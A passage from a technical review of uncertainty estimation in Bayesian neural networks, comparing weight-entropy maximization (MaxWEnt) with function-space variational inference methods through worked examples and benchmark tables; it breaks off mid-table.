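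The proof assumes that the activation function preserves the order of first and second moments, so a choice of widths that gives the weighted sums a larger mean or mean square must do the same for the activations. Strictly, this fails for ReLU. Widening the first layer's weights leaves the mean of a unit's weighted sum unchanged but raises its average output. For a Gaussian sum centred on zero, increasing the standard deviation from 1 to 2 raises the average output from 0.40 to 0.80. The proof needs only a weaker condition, that sums with equal moments give activations with equal moments, which is more plausible but still an approximation.

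De Mathelin and colleagues offer the formula as an explanation rather than a way to compute the widths, since $a_k$ and $\sigma_j$ depend on the widths. In a small classifier with three hidden layers, they found the predicted inverse relation in every layer. In an ordinary mean-field network, the relation was clear only in the first layer.

They found that the logarithm pushes narrow weights too hard early in training, and they prefer to maximize the sum of the widths. This sum is not entropy, since widths of 0.01 and 3 have a larger sum than widths of 1 and 1 but 3.5 nats less entropy. In the linear model, the optimal variance becomes $\lambda^2/(4a_k^4)$, so the weight on the weaker feature above would get 10,000 times the variance instead of 100 times. Maximizing the sum therefore concentrates variation in weakly used directions even more than maximizing entropy does.

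### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The first test was a one-dimensional regression with training points in two clusters. The intervals from a deep ensemble, dropout and a mean-field network were so narrow away from the data that much of the true curve lay outside them. MaxWEnt with independent widths did well beyond the clusters but was still overconfident between them. The SVD version was suitably uncertain in both places. At one stage of training, its weights had a typical width of 0.99, compared with 0.29 for the independent version.

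De Mathelin and colleagues then split eight UCI regression data sets along the main direction of variation in the inputs. For extrapolation, they trained on the middle half and treated the rest as out-of-distribution. For interpolation, they did the reverse. They also trained networks to count vehicles in traffic-camera images and tested whether the networks' uncertainty could flag images from new cameras, images largely blocked by a big vehicle, and images from later in a day when rain reached the lens. The table gives AUROC:

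| | Extrapolation | Interpolation | New cameras | Big vehicle | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of five | 0.759 | 0.676 | 0.521 | 0.779 | 0.775 |
| Mean-field network | 0.789 | 0.507 | 0.510 | 0.623 | 0.767 |
| MaxWEnt, independent widths | 0.776 | 0.590 | 0.512 | 0.787 | 0.773 |
| MaxWEnt, SVD | 0.882 | 0.861 | 0.923 | 0.870 | 0.857 |
| Five MaxWEnt networks, SVD | 0.927 | 0.873 | 0.969 | 0.886 | 0.867 |

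The SVD version did much better than the alternatives on all five averages, even with a single network. With independent widths, a single MaxWEnt network was no better overall than a deep ensemble. The UCI figures come from one run per data set, but gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

The weather test also shows why de Mathelin and colleagues distrust likelihood as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. As raindrops hid more cars, the deep ensemble stayed confident, while MaxWEnt's intervals widened. But the human annotator had counted only the visible cars, so the labels were wrong too. The ensemble would probably have had a higher likelihood than MaxWEnt on those labels.

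The largest comparison used OpenOOD, an image-classification benchmark with more than thirty competing methods. This test used independent widths because the SVD version had been developed only for fully connected layers. A single MaxWEnt network ranked third at recognizing classes left out of training, second on near outliers and eighth on far ones. An ensemble of five ranked first on the first two tasks and third on far outliers, so the paper's claim of a top-three place in every configuration applies only to the ensemble. These results are the best evidence that MaxWEnt can work without the SVD, although independent widths still adapt to how active each neuron is.

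### The cost on familiar inputs

The wide distribution makes worse predictions on data like the training data. On the UCI extrapolation splits, the average log predictive score on familiar test data was 0.69 for the deep ensemble and 0.04 for five MaxWEnt networks with the SVD. The MaxWEnt intervals were on average more than 50 times as wide as the ensemble's. They covered 82% of the targets, short of the 95% goal, while the ensemble's covered 61%.

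De Mathelin and colleagues accept this drawback and don't recommend MaxWEnt for improving accuracy. They suggest using the full distribution only to decide whether an input is familiar, and a clipped version, which limits how far each weight can move, to make the prediction. With the limit chosen on validation data, the score recovered to 0.71 and the intervals were only 12% wider than the ensemble's.

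### Where the two claims meet

The results of Pequignot and colleagues and those of de Mathelin and colleagues are compatible, because the effect of entropy on predictions depends on the direction in which the weights vary. Close to the trained network, a small change of weights changes the output at $x$ by roughly $J(x)(w-\bar w)$, where $J(x)$ holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. If the weights vary independently along perpendicular directions $v_k$ of length 1, with standard deviations $\phi_k$, then

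$$\operatorname{Var}[f(x)]\approx\sum_k\phi_k^2\,\bigl(J(x)v_k\bigr)^2,\qquad H=\sum_k\ln\phi_k+\text{constant}.$$

Doubling any $\phi_k$ adds $\ln2$ to the entropy, but the effect on predictions depends on $J(x)v_k$. If $J(x)v_k$ is zero at the training inputs but not at some new input, the doubling increases disagreement at the new input without changing the fit to the training data. If it is zero at every input, as for an exact symmetry or the incoming weights of a cancelled filter, the doubling doesn't increase disagreement at any input.

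The original two-weight example, in which the sensors always agreed during training, illustrates both cases. If one sensor later fails, variation in $w_1-w_2$ will make the sampled predictors disagree. But if a software error copies one sensor's reading into both columns, $x_1$ will always equal $x_2$, and variation in $w_1-w_2$ will never affect the predictions. The training data are identical in the two cases, so $s_k^2$ is zero for this direction in both. The optimal variance is therefore infinite, and only the bounds on the weights or early stopping can limit it.

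MaxWEnt's design probably keeps much of its entropy out of exact symmetries. Rescaling a ReLU unit moves its incoming and outgoing weights along a curve without changing the function, but a distribution centred on one frozen network cannot follow that curve far. For example, a straight step from weights of 1 and 1 in the curve's initial direction can lead to 1.5 and 0.5, whose product is 0.75 instead of 1. This changes the function at the training inputs too, so the loss discourages such steps. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (2024) links the severe underfitting of networks sampled from a Laplace approximation to a similar failure to treat equivalent weights alike. The hypernetwork of Pequignot and colleagues had no frozen centre, so it was freer to move along these curves.

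### Entropy or the choice of directions

The SVD version changes both the directions in which the weights vary and the amount of entropy, so either could explain its advantage. The linear model supports the first explanation. In that model, the SVD solution has covariance $\lambda(X^\top X/n)^{-1}$, where the rows of $X$ are the training inputs. With $\lambda$ set to match the ELBO, this solution is exactly the posterior under a flat prior, while independent widths give the mean-field approximation to it. The SVD version therefore does better in this case because it captures correlations between weights.

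An experiment by de Mathelin and colleagues comes closer to separating the two explanations. They used a Gaussian prior centred on the frozen network and varied its variance and the directions of the widths independently. The average AUROC on the UCI data was:

| Widths | Prior variance | Extrapolation | Interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1 | 0.761 | 0.524 |
| Independent | 10¹⁰ | 0.775 | 0.559 |
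| SVD | 0.1 | 0.795 | 0.656 |
| SVD | 10¹⁰ | 0.843 | 0.783 |

Changing the directions while keeping the narrow prior helped more than removing the limit on entropy while keeping independent widths. A wider prior also helped, and it helped more than three times as much with the SVD as without it, so entropy evidently matters once the directions are good.

They also varied $\lambda$ in the SVD version on the traffic images. This is the kind of comparison within one method that the hypernetwork experiment lacked. Entropy here means the average of $\ln\phi_k^2$:

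| λ | New cameras: entropy | AUROC | Big vehicle: entropy | AUROC | Weather: entropy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −3.47 | 0.53 | −3.19 | 0.74 | −3.36 | 0.80 |
| 1 | −3.20 | 0.76 | −2.88 | 0.78 | −3.21 | 0.77 |
| 10 | −2.80 | 0.90 | −2.45 | 0.82 | −2.55 | 0.85 |
| 100 | −1.85 | 0.97 | −1.59 | 0.89 | −1.66 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | −2.04 | 0.61 | −2.03 | 0.78 | −2.01 | 0.82 |

Up to $\lambda=100$, entropy and detection rose together with one small exception. The setting with the most entropy had the best detection in all three tests. However, $\lambda=1{,}000$ gave more entropy and a lower validation loss than $\lambda=10$, but worse detection every time. This contradicts the rule that, of two distributions that fit equally well, the one with more entropy is better. Unstable training at $\lambda=1{,}000$ may explain the result, but the problem did not show in either the entropy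 or the validation loss.

A method with very low weight entropy provides further evidence that the directions in which weights vary matter. In *Bayes without Underfitting*, Miani, Roy and Hauberg (2024) fit a Gaussian around a trained network's weights. It has equal variance in every direction that leaves the training outputs unchanged to first order, and zero variance in the others. They chose equal variances to isolate the effect of the directions. In the linearized network, the predictions have zero variance at the training inputs. At a new input, the variance is positive if the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the weights are not a linear combination of those at the training inputs.

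This Gaussian has zero variance in some directions, so its entropy is minus infinity. A Laplace approximation with independent weights has finite entropy but was worse at detecting outliers. For networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, with MNIST digits as outliers, Miani and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.861 for their method and 0.726 for the independent Laplace approximation. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as outliers, the scores were 0.881 and 0.836, though the confidence of the single trained network gave 0.874. On Fashion-MNIST, their method also kept the network's accuracy at 89.7%, while the independent approximation lowered it to 85.5%.

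Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, had earlier scored each input by how strongly its prediction responds to weight changes in directions where the training loss is nearly flat. On four data sets, the score's correlation with the disagreement among twenty separately trained networks ranged from 0.50 to 0.87. Flat directions around a single network can therefore help predict, without measuring entropy, where other training runs will disagree.

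A cleaner test would hold the entropy and training loss fixed and change only the directions. In the closest recent experiment, Gillis and Spadon used a weight penalty that did not account for how the features varied, and it did little to diversify the predictions.

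## Running variational inference on functions

If an objective compares distributions over functions, redundant changes of weights cannot affect it, so there is no need to standardize the weights or choose directions for them. The objective is the usual ELBO with the divergence moved to predictor space:

$$\mathcal L(q)=\mathbb E_q[\ln p(\mathcal D\mid f)]-\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(f)\,\|\,p(f)\bigr).$$

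The user can also specify a prior over functions by properties such as smoothness or periodicity, which are hard to express through weights. However, this divergence is difficult to compute, and it is infinite for some of the most attractive priors.

### A divergence built from finite sets of inputs

The usual formula for a KL divergence compares two densities, and a density needs a notion of volume. There is no suitable volume in an infinite-dimensional space of functions. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, avoid the problem by comparing outputs at finite sets of inputs. If $f^{\mathcal X}$ is the vector of outputs at the inputs $\mathcal X$, they prove that

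$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(f)\,\|\,p(f)\bigr)=\sup_{\mathcal X\ \text{finite}}\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(f^{\mathcal X})\,\|\,p(f^{\mathcal X})\bigr).$$

The supremum is the smallest number that the divergence does not exceed on any finite set of inputs. Adding an input to a set can raise the divergence but cannot lower it.

In the two-weight example, the mean-field fit's divergence from the prior is 1.471 nats when measured at the input (1, 1) alone and 2.942 nats when (1, −1) is added. The outputs at these two inputs determine both weights, so further inputs cannot increase the divergence, and 2.942 nats is the supremum.

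For the exact posterior, the second input adds nothing to the 1.808 nats at (1, 1). Sun and colleagues show that, in general, the divergence of the exact posterior from the prior equals the divergence at the training inputs alone. Once we know a function's values at those inputs, the data give no more information about it, so the posterior and the prior assign the same distribution to its values everywhere else.

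### Training with sampled inputs

Sun and colleagues mostly use Gaussian process priors. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. Its kernel gives the covariance between the function's values at any two inputs. A kernel that falls slowly with distance produces smooth functions, and a periodic kernel produces repeating ones.

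The approximate posterior is still a network with an independent Gaussian for each weight. A training step adjusts the means and widths of these Gaussians as follows:

1. Take a batch of training examples and draw some further inputs at random from a box around the data.
2. Draw networks from $q$ and compute their outputs at all of these inputs.
3. Estimate the gradient of $\ln q(f^{\mathcal X})$ from the sampled outputs with a spectral method.
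4. Compute the gradient of $\ln p(f^{\mathcal X})$ from the Gaussian process formula. If the prior has no formula, estimate this gradient from samples too.
5. Multiply the difference between the two gradients by the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the means and widths. This gives the gradient of the divergence. Combine it with the gradient of the log likelihood and take a step.

In symbols, if $\phi$ stands for the means and widths and $\xi$ for the noise that selects a network, the last step uses

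$$\nabla_\phi\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb E_\xi\left[\Bigl(\frac{\partial f^{\mathcal X}}{\partial\phi}\Bigr)^{\!\top}\bigl(\nabla_f\ln q(f^{\mathcal X})-\nabla_f\ln p(f^{\mathcal X})\bigr)\right].$$

The main approximation replaces the supremum with an average over random sets of inputs. Each set gives a divergence no larger than the true one, so the prior has too little influence. If each set contained every training input, the objective would still be a lower bound on the log evidence, but in practice each set contains only a batch of them.

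Sun and colleagues compensate by giving the divergence more weight. They divide it by the batch size instead of the number of training examples used in the formula. With batches of 20 from about 455 houses in the Boston data, this increases the divergence's weight by a factor of about 23.

### Results against inference on weights

On small regression data sets, with 50 hidden units, Sun and colleagues compared their method with mean-field inference on weights:

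| Data set | Test error, weights | Test error, functions | Log predictive score, weights | Log predictive score, functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 3.17 | 2.38 | −2.60 | −2.30 |
| Concrete | 5.68 | 4.94 | −3.15 | −3.10 |
| Energy | 0.57 | 0.41 | −1.50 | −0.68 |
| Wine | 0.64 | 0.67 | −0.98 | −1.04 |
| Yacht | 1.17 | 0.61 | −2.41 | −1.03 |

The difference was much larger for big networks. On data from a power plant, both methods had an error of about 4.1 with one hidden layer of 100 units. With five layers of 500 units, the weight-space method's error rose to 17.2, while the function-space method's fell to 3.5. This fits the collapse of wide mean-field networks described earlier. A prior on functions does not change when the network grows, so the extra weights add no penalty.

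In networks with five hidden layers of 100 units each, inference on functions gave a lower error on four of five larger data sets but a better log predictive score on only two.

These comparisons change the prior as well as the space. The weight-space networks had a standard prior on weights, whereas the function-space networks had a Gaussian process prior whose kernel Sun and colleagues had fitted to the training data. In one test, they took 20 noisy points from a sine curve and used a periodic kernel. The function-space network continued the wave beyond the data, much as the Gaussian process did by itself. The weight-space network did not even fit the training points. When they reduced its KL term by a factor of 1,000, it fitted the points but did not continue the wave. The periodicity must have come from the prior, because the network had none built in.

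The prior also seems to explain much of the success on contextual bandits. In these problems, an agent repeatedly chooses an action and learns the reward of only that action, so it needs to know where it is uncertain. The score is the loss from wrong choices as a percentage of the loss from choosing at random. Over eight problems, weight-space networks of two sizes averaged 57% and 68%, and function-space networks of six sizes averaged between 44% and 49%. But the Gaussian process used as the prior scored 46.5% by itself, and Monte Carlo dropout, which uses no function-space inference, scored 48.3%.

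### Why the divergence can be infinite

The smallest network has one parameter, a bias $w$, and outputs $f(x)=w$ at every input. Let $w$ be standard normal, and let the prior be a Gaussian process with mean 0 and variance 1 everywhere. At any single input, the network and the prior give the same output distribution, so the divergence between them is zero.

At two inputs, the network's outputs are always equal, so they lie on a diagonal line in the plane. The Gaussian process spreads its probability over the whole plane and gives that line probability zero. A KL divergence is infinite whenever $q$ puts probability where the prior puts none, so it is infinite here for every distribution of $w$.

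Burt and colleagues prove that the divergence is also infinite for networks in general. The outputs of a network with $k$ weights at $k+1$ inputs lie on a surface of at most $k$ dimensions, which has probability zero under a typical Gaussian process. Their proof requires only that outputs do not change infinitely fast with the weights, which is true of all common networks. The 751-weight network for the Boston data has 50 ReLU units, and the weights of each can be rescaled without changing the network's outputs. Those outputs therefore lie on a surface of at most 701 dimensions, so 702 suitable inputs are enough to make the divergence infinite.

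If an objective equals minus infinity for every $q$, we cannot use it to distinguish good approximations from bad ones. Reversing the order of the two distributions or switching to another divergence of the same family does not help, since each of these divergences also takes its maximum value for every $q$. But an infinite divergence does not mean that a network approximates a Gaussian process badly. Burt and colleagues point to finite models such as random Fourier features, which approximate Gaussian processes well even though the divergence is infinite.

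The divergence can also be infinite between two networks of different widths. Along a line through input space, a network with one hidden layer of $k$ ReLU units almost surely has $k+1$ straight pieces. Counting the pieces therefore distinguishes a network with 50 units from one with 51, so the divergence between any two smooth distributions over their weights is infinite in predictor space. If both networks have the same architecture, the divergence in predictor space is finite whenever the divergence on weights is.

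### What a finite set of inputs hides

Sun and colleagues used 25 inputs per step on the small data sets. The outputs of a network with 751 weights can vary in all 25 dimensions, so the divergence at those inputs can be finite, and a researcher cannot tell from training that the full divergence is infinite.

They also add a little Gaussian noise to the outputs of both distributions to stabilize the calculation. This makes the divergence finite at any finite set of inputs, but its value then depends on the amount of noise. In the one-parameter example, if the Gaussian process gives the values at two inputs a correlation of 0.5, the divergence is 1.5 nats with noise of standard deviation 0.1, 3.8 nats with 0.01, and 6.1 nats with 0.001.

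Even when the divergence between functions is finite, comparing them at a finite set of inputs can also miss part of it. In the two-weight example, suppose that the approximation allows correlated weights and that training compares functions only at the input (1, −1). The likelihood depends on the sum of the weights, but the divergence depends only on their difference. No term in the objective then favors uncertainty about the sum, so training shrinks its variance to zero and the predictions at the training inputs become completely certain.

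To measure such errors, Burt and colleagues used linear regression on fixed features, where the exact posterior has a formula and the divergence is finite and equal in both spaces. They compared training with the exact divergence, the divergence at a fixed set of inputs, and the divergence at a new random set of inputs each step. Both approximations overfitted. With a fixed set, the prior constrains the weights only in directions that affect predictions at those inputs, and the average prediction is partly an ordinary least-squares fit. Resampling the inputs brought the result closer to the exact posterior. Adding the spectral gradient estimate generally made the result worse, and much worse on the Boston and Concrete data.

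Resampling therefore helps, but good test scores alone do not show that the method approximates the posterior well, because an inaccurate approximation can also predict well when the model itself is wrong. The linear benchmark avoids this ambiguity, although a method that works there may still fail in a deep network.

### Linearizing the network

Rudner and colleagues keep the divergence finite by using the same architecture for the prior and the approximate posterior. They then make it computable by replacing the network with a linear approximation around its mean weights $m$:

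$$f_\theta(\mathcal X)\approx f_m(\mathcal X)+J(\mathcal X)(\theta-m),$$

where $J$ again contains the derivatives. If the weights are Gaussian with covariance $S$, the approximate outputs are Gaussian with mean $f_m(\mathcal X)$ and covariance $JSJ^\top$. The divergence between two Gaussians has a simple formula, so there is no density to estimate from samples.

The method uses this approximation only in the divergence, and keeps the original network for the likelihood and the final predictions. To save computation, it includes only the last layer's weights in the covariance and represents the variation in earlier layers with a single random draw. It estimates the supremum by taking the largest divergence among several random sets of inputs, an estimate that Rudner and colleagues call crude.

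They tested the method on image classifiers too large for earlier function-space methods. In this table, the function-space method uses images of a single random colour as its extra inputs:

| | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | AUROC, MNIST outliers | CIFAR-10 accuracy | AUROC, SVHN outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field inference on weights | 91.0% | 0.931 | 90.0% | 0.921 |
| Linearized inference on functions | 93.1% | 0.962 | 93.4% | 0.948 |
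| Single trained network | 91.7% | 0.870 | 93.2% | 0.947 |
| Deep ensemble | 92.5% | 0.892 | 95.1% | 0.980 |

Inference on functions did better than inference on weights in every column. But on CIFAR-10 it was barely better than a single ordinary network, so most of its advantage there came from avoiding the harm that mean-field inference on weights did. When the extra inputs were photographs from a related data set, the SVHN score rose to 0.981, about the same as the ensemble's.

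The linear approximation is accurate only when the weights vary little. Take the toy network $f(x)=abx$ from earlier, with $a$ and $b$ independent and centred on 1. If each has a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance of the slope is 0.0201, and the linear approximation gives 0.0200. If each has a standard deviation of 1, the variance is 3, and the approximation gives 2.

The derivatives vanish at $a=b=0$, where a standard prior is centred, so the approximation gives zero variance, although the true variance is 1. Rudner and colleagues choose priors with high predictive uncertainty, which makes large errors of this kind more likely. Using the same architecture for both distributions also rules out an exact Gaussian process prior.

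### Changing the divergence

*Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (Lee, Koo and Kim, 2026) reports that Cinquin and Bamler remove this restriction with a regularized KL divergence, which allows Gaussian process priors. This divergence compares two Gaussian distributions over functions after adding a small constant to the variance of each in every direction. For the outputs, this resembles the added noise above, except that the noise variance grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

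If the noise is fixed, adding inputs makes it easier to tell a network from a Gaussian process, and the divergence grows without limit. If the noise grows in proportion to the number of inputs, the divergence approaches a finite value. The weakness of this approach is that the user has to choose the constant of proportionality. If it is too small, tiny differences that hardly affect predictions dominate the divergence, and if it is too large, the prior has little effect.

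A Wasserstein distance also avoids infinite values, because it measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It stays finite even when one distribution lies on a line and the other fills the plane. *Generalized Matheron Variational Implicit Processes* (October 2026) mentions work by Wild and colleagues that replaces the KL divergence with other discrepancies between Gaussian distributions over functions. The Wasserstein distance is a natural candidate.

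For two Gaussians with the same mean and the same principal directions, the squared distance is the sum of the squared differences between their standard deviations. In the one-parameter example, again with a correlation of 0.5, this gives

$$W^2=\bigl(\sqrt2-\sqrt{1.5}\bigr)^2+\bigl(0-\sqrt{0.5}\bigr)^2\approx0.54.$$

The KL divergence is infinite here because the network does not vary in the direction of the second term. If a Wasserstein distance replaces the KL divergence, the objective is no longer an ELBO and may not be a lower bound on the log evidence. The Wasserstein distance also depends on units. Recording house prices in dollars instead of thousands of dollars multiplies the squared distance by a million but leaves the KL divergence unchanged. The user must therefore decide how much the distance should count relative to the fit.

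One can also avoid a divergence between distributions altogether by using a Laplace approximation with a prior on functions. Training looks for a single network that fits the data and whose outputs at some chosen inputs have high density under a Gaussian process. The Gaussian around its weights then has precision matrix

$$\frac1{\sigma^2}J^\top J+J_C^\top K^{-1}J_C.$$

The first term comes from the data, as before. In the second, $J_C$ holds the derivatives at the chosen inputs, and $K$ is the Gaussian process's covariance matrix at those inputs. In the one-parameter example, the second term is $2/(1+0.5)=1.33$, so without data the bias has variance 0.75. This is the variance that the Gaussian process gives to the common value when its two outputs are equal. The result is finite and sensible, but the approximation describes only the region around one trained network. Weight changes that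 don't affect the outputs at either the training inputs or the chosen inputs have zero precision, so they need a further prior to keep their variance finite.

### Functions made from draws of the prior

Another option is to choose a family of distributions that stays compatible with the prior. *Approximating Measures on Function Spaces* (Baptista, Hosseini and Hsu, 2026) studies distributions that change only a finite number of features of a random function, such as its values at a few inputs, and leave the rest to the prior. To draw a function, one first draws those features from the new distribution, then samples the rest of the function from the prior given those features.

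Suppose we observe only the squares of a function's values at two inputs. The signs remain unknown, so the posterior for the two values can have four peaks. We can describe this distribution in two dimensions, and a Gaussian process supplies the rest of each function exactly. The approximation and the posterior complete the function in the same way, so the chain rule reduces their divergence to the divergence between their distributions over the two values. That divergence is finite for any reasonable approximation.

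Completing the function is harder when the prior is an implicit process, a distribution over functions that one can sample but whose density has no formula. Examples include a Bayesian neural network prior and a physical simulator with random settings. Variational implicit processes, proposed in 2018, draw a fixed collection of functions from the prior and represent every new function as a weighted sum of these. They infer only the coefficients, so the divergence is between two distributions over perhaps 20 numbers.

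The method is limited to functions in the space spanned by the original draws. With 20 draws and more than 20 informative data points, the data can determine the coefficient of every draw, leaving little uncertainty even far from the data. When *Generalized Matheron Variational Implicit Processes* tested the method on forecasts of electricity use, intervals meant to contain 90% of the observations contained only 26%.

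Sparse implicit processes, from 2021, summarize a function by its outputs at a small set of inputs, called inducing points. They do not confine functions to a fixed span in the same way, but they estimate the divergence between two implicit distributions at these inputs by training a classifier to tell samples of one from samples of the other. This estimate has the classifier problems described earlier, though the classifier works in fewer dimensions than it would on the weights.

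### Correcting a prior draw

The October 2026 paper, by Ortega, Masegosa and Nielsen, keeps the inducing points but avoids the classifier. It draws a fresh function $g$ from the prior for every sample, replaces its values at the inducing inputs $Z$ with learned values $u$, and spreads the correction to other inputs:

$$f(x)=g(x)+\hat K(x,Z)\,\hat K(Z,Z)^{-1}\,\bigl[u-g(Z)\bigr].$$

The covariances $\hat K$ are estimated from a large set of prior draws. Suppose a prior draw has the value 0.4 at the only inducing input, and the learned value there is 1.0. The draw then rises by 0.6 at that input. It rises by 0.3 at another input with the same prior variance and a correlation of 0.5, and does not change where the correlation is zero. Far from the inducing inputs, the sampled functions therefore vary as they do under the prior.

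Statisticians call this correction Matheron's rule. Baptista and colleagues explain that it gives exact conditional samples from a Gaussian process, because the conditional covariance does not depend on the observed values. For other priors it is only an approximation.

The method uses the same correction for the approximate posterior and a surrogate prior. The two differ only in the distribution of $u$, so the divergence between them reduces to one between two Gaussians of modest dimension, which has an exact formula. On the electricity forecasts, which used 96 inducing inputs, the 90% intervals contained 87% of the observations.

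*Generalized Matheron Variational Implicit Processes* also compares the main function-space methods on nine UCI regression data sets. This table counts the data sets on which each method had better average results than mean-field inference on weights, and gives the Boston results as an example:

| | Lower test error | Better log predictive score | Boston test error | Boston log predictive score |
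|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field inference on weights | – | – | 3.93 | −2.76 |
| Functional variational networks | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 4.17 | −5.24 |
| Linearized inference on functions | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6.39 | −11.32 |
| Variational implicit processes | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6.49 | −4,245 |
| Sparse implicit processes | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 3.22 | −3.27 |
| Generalized Matheron processes | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 3.32 | −3.11 |

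The new method had a lower error than the weight-space baseline on every data set, though on some the difference was within the variation between runs. Its log predictive score was better on seven, equal on one and worse on Boston. All five function-space methods scored worse than the baseline on Boston, some by a very large margin, so inference on functions does not by itself protect against overconfidence.

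The Boston result for functional variational networks contrasts with the clear advantage that Sun and colleagues reported in 2019. Their prior was a Gaussian process fitted to the data, whereas the new comparison used a small Bayesian neural network. The change of prior probably explains part of the difference in results, but other training details also differed. The generalized Matheron method also adjusted its prior to the training data, so its lead over the weight-space baseline is not due only to the choice of space.

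With much more data, the new method's lead nearly disappeared. When predicting the release years of songs, its error was 8.98, compared with 8.95 for the weight-space baseline. For flight delays, its error was 37.6 and the baseline's was 37.9. The log predictive scores were equal to two decimal places on both data sets.

The surrogate prior has the same mean and covariance as the original, apart from estimation error, but it can lose other structure. In a test with a predator-prey simulator, every prior draw obeyed the simulator's equations almost exactly, with an average violation of about 0.000001. After the correction, the violation was 0.31. The forecasts were still good. Their error was 0.32, compared with 0.50 for variational implicit processes, and their 90% intervals contained 90% of the observations. But the sampled curves no longer solved the equations, which would matter to someone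 who had chosen the prior because its draws did.

### A penalty on functions with the divergence left on weights

Lee and colleagues (June 2026) use a prior on functions without computing a divergence between distributions over functions. They predict the paths of ships with a neural ordinary differential equation. A network outputs how fast a ship's position, speed and heading are changing, and a numerical solver adds up the changes to give a path. A Gaussian process prior on the paths would be intractable because it would have to pass through the solver, and linearizing the solver's output would be unstable over long periods.

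They therefore keep the ELBO on weights and add a penalty on the network's outputs at a fixed set of states. Up to a constant, the penalty for one sampled network is

$$R(\theta)=\frac12\sum_j\mathbf f_j^\top K^{-1}\mathbf f_j,$$

where $\mathbf f_j$ lists output $j$ at those states and $K$ is the covariance matrix that a Gaussian process would give to them. This is the negative log density of the outputs under the Gaussian process, and the objective subtracts $\lambda$ times its average over $q$. A density at a finite set of points is finite for any particular network, whereas the KL divergence is infinite because it also involves the density of $q$ over functions.

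The penalty favours smooth outputs. Suppose there is one output, and its values at two nearby states have a correlation of 0.9. The penalty is 0.53 if both values are 1, and 10 if they are 1 and −1.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on 40 ship paths from New York Harbor. They fitted a new network to 10–20 minutes of each path and predicted the next ten minutes. The penalized states were mostly near turns and changes of speed:

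| | Inference on weights | With the penalty on functions |
|---|---|---|
| Average position error | 3.03 km | 2.66 km |
| Position error after ten minutes | 4.47 km | 3.82 km |
| Continuous ranked probability score | 1.51 km | 1.41 km |
| Negative log likelihood | 18.90 | 18.96 |

Lower is better in every row. The continuous ranked probability score measures how close the whole predictive distribution is to the true position. The penalty reduced the average position error by 12% and improved this score by 7%, but the likelihood was slightly worse. Errors varied widely between ships (standard deviation about 1.7 km), so 40 paths are too few to be confident about gains of this size without comparing the methods ship by ship.

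The penalty also constrains the ships' rates of change at the chosen states only. Two networks that agree there can still produce different paths.

Lee and colleagues point out that their objective is an ordinary ELBO on weights with a modified prior, proportional to $p(\theta)\,e^{-\lambda R(\theta)}$. This prior contains information about functions, but the entropy term still measures the spread of the weights, so the incentive to switch off hidden units remains.

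## Choosing the inputs and the space

Inference on functions requires choosing the inputs at which to compare predictors. Inference on weights does not require this choice, although a prior on weights still implies more variation at some inputs than at others. *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (Qiu, Rudner and colleagues, 2023) points out that the input distribution ν determines the geometry of predictor space. If ν covers only photographs, for example, differences between two image classifiers on random noise do not count toward the distance between them.

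### Training inputs, a box, borrowed data or a mixture

Training inputs are always available, but the likelihood already constrains the predictors there. Sampling uniformly from a box, as Pequignot and colleagues did, also covers the gaps between training points. For images, researchers often use a related data set, as Rudner and colleagues did when they used CIFAR-100 for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Sun and colleagues mixed training inputs with random ones. They also considered searching for the inputs with the largest divergence, but such a search tends to end near the training data, where the data are most informative about the function.

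The two-weight example shows what these choices do. Suppose the approximation is a Gaussian that allows correlated weights, and the divergence compares functions only at the listed inputs:

| Inputs compared | Standard deviation of predictions at (1, 1) | Standard deviation of predictions at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Training input (1, 1) | 0.141 | Undetermined |
| Auxiliary input (1, −1) | 0 | 1.414 |
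| Both | 0.141 | 1.414 |

Only the mixture recovers the exact posterior. With the training input alone, the objective does not depend on $w_1-w_2$, so the spread of predictions at (1, −1) depends on where training started. Inference on weights with the same family also gives the exact posterior, even if nobody anticipated the input (1, −1), because the prior covers every direction in parameter space. Inference on weights therefore provides some default uncertainty at every input, though it may be a poor default.

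In a neural network, ν affects predictions even at inputs it doesn't cover, because the same weights affect predictions at many inputs. But a poor choice of ν can still increase test error. Qiu and colleagues trained a model built from 200 sine and cosine waves on inputs between −1 and 1. Test error was higher when ν covered only the interval from −0.1 to 0.1 than when it matched the test inputs. With evenly spaced comparison points, adding more points reduced the error until there were 200, which is two per cycle of the fastest wave.

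Covering a box this finely is impossible in many dimensions. A grid with 200 values for each of the 13 Boston Housing features would have about $8\times10^{29}$ points. Sampling points at random avoids the need for a grid but leaves most of the box unexplored.

A box is also a problem for images, because points drawn at random from it look like static. If each of the 784 pixels in a small greyscale image has a random brightness between 0 and 1, the average brightness is almost always within 0.03 of one half. Predictors can differ on static but agree on every photograph, or the reverse. Text has no obvious box, because there are no points between one word and another. Words drawn at random also almost never form a sentence.

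*FSP-Laplace* (2024) recommends a set of inputs that covers every input the model might plausibly receive in use. It draws them uniformly in low dimensions and from other data sets in high dimensions. *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks* (2023) draws its inputs from a distribution instead of keeping a fixed set, to cover a larger region.

### How much borrowed data can change

Cinquin and Bamler (2024), in *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence*, compared random images with KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, as the extra inputs. The networks learned to classify the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST. The last column gives the share of images that a threshold on uncertainty correctly sorted into familiar and unfamiliar:

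| Method | Extra inputs | Accuracy | Calibration error | Outlier detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
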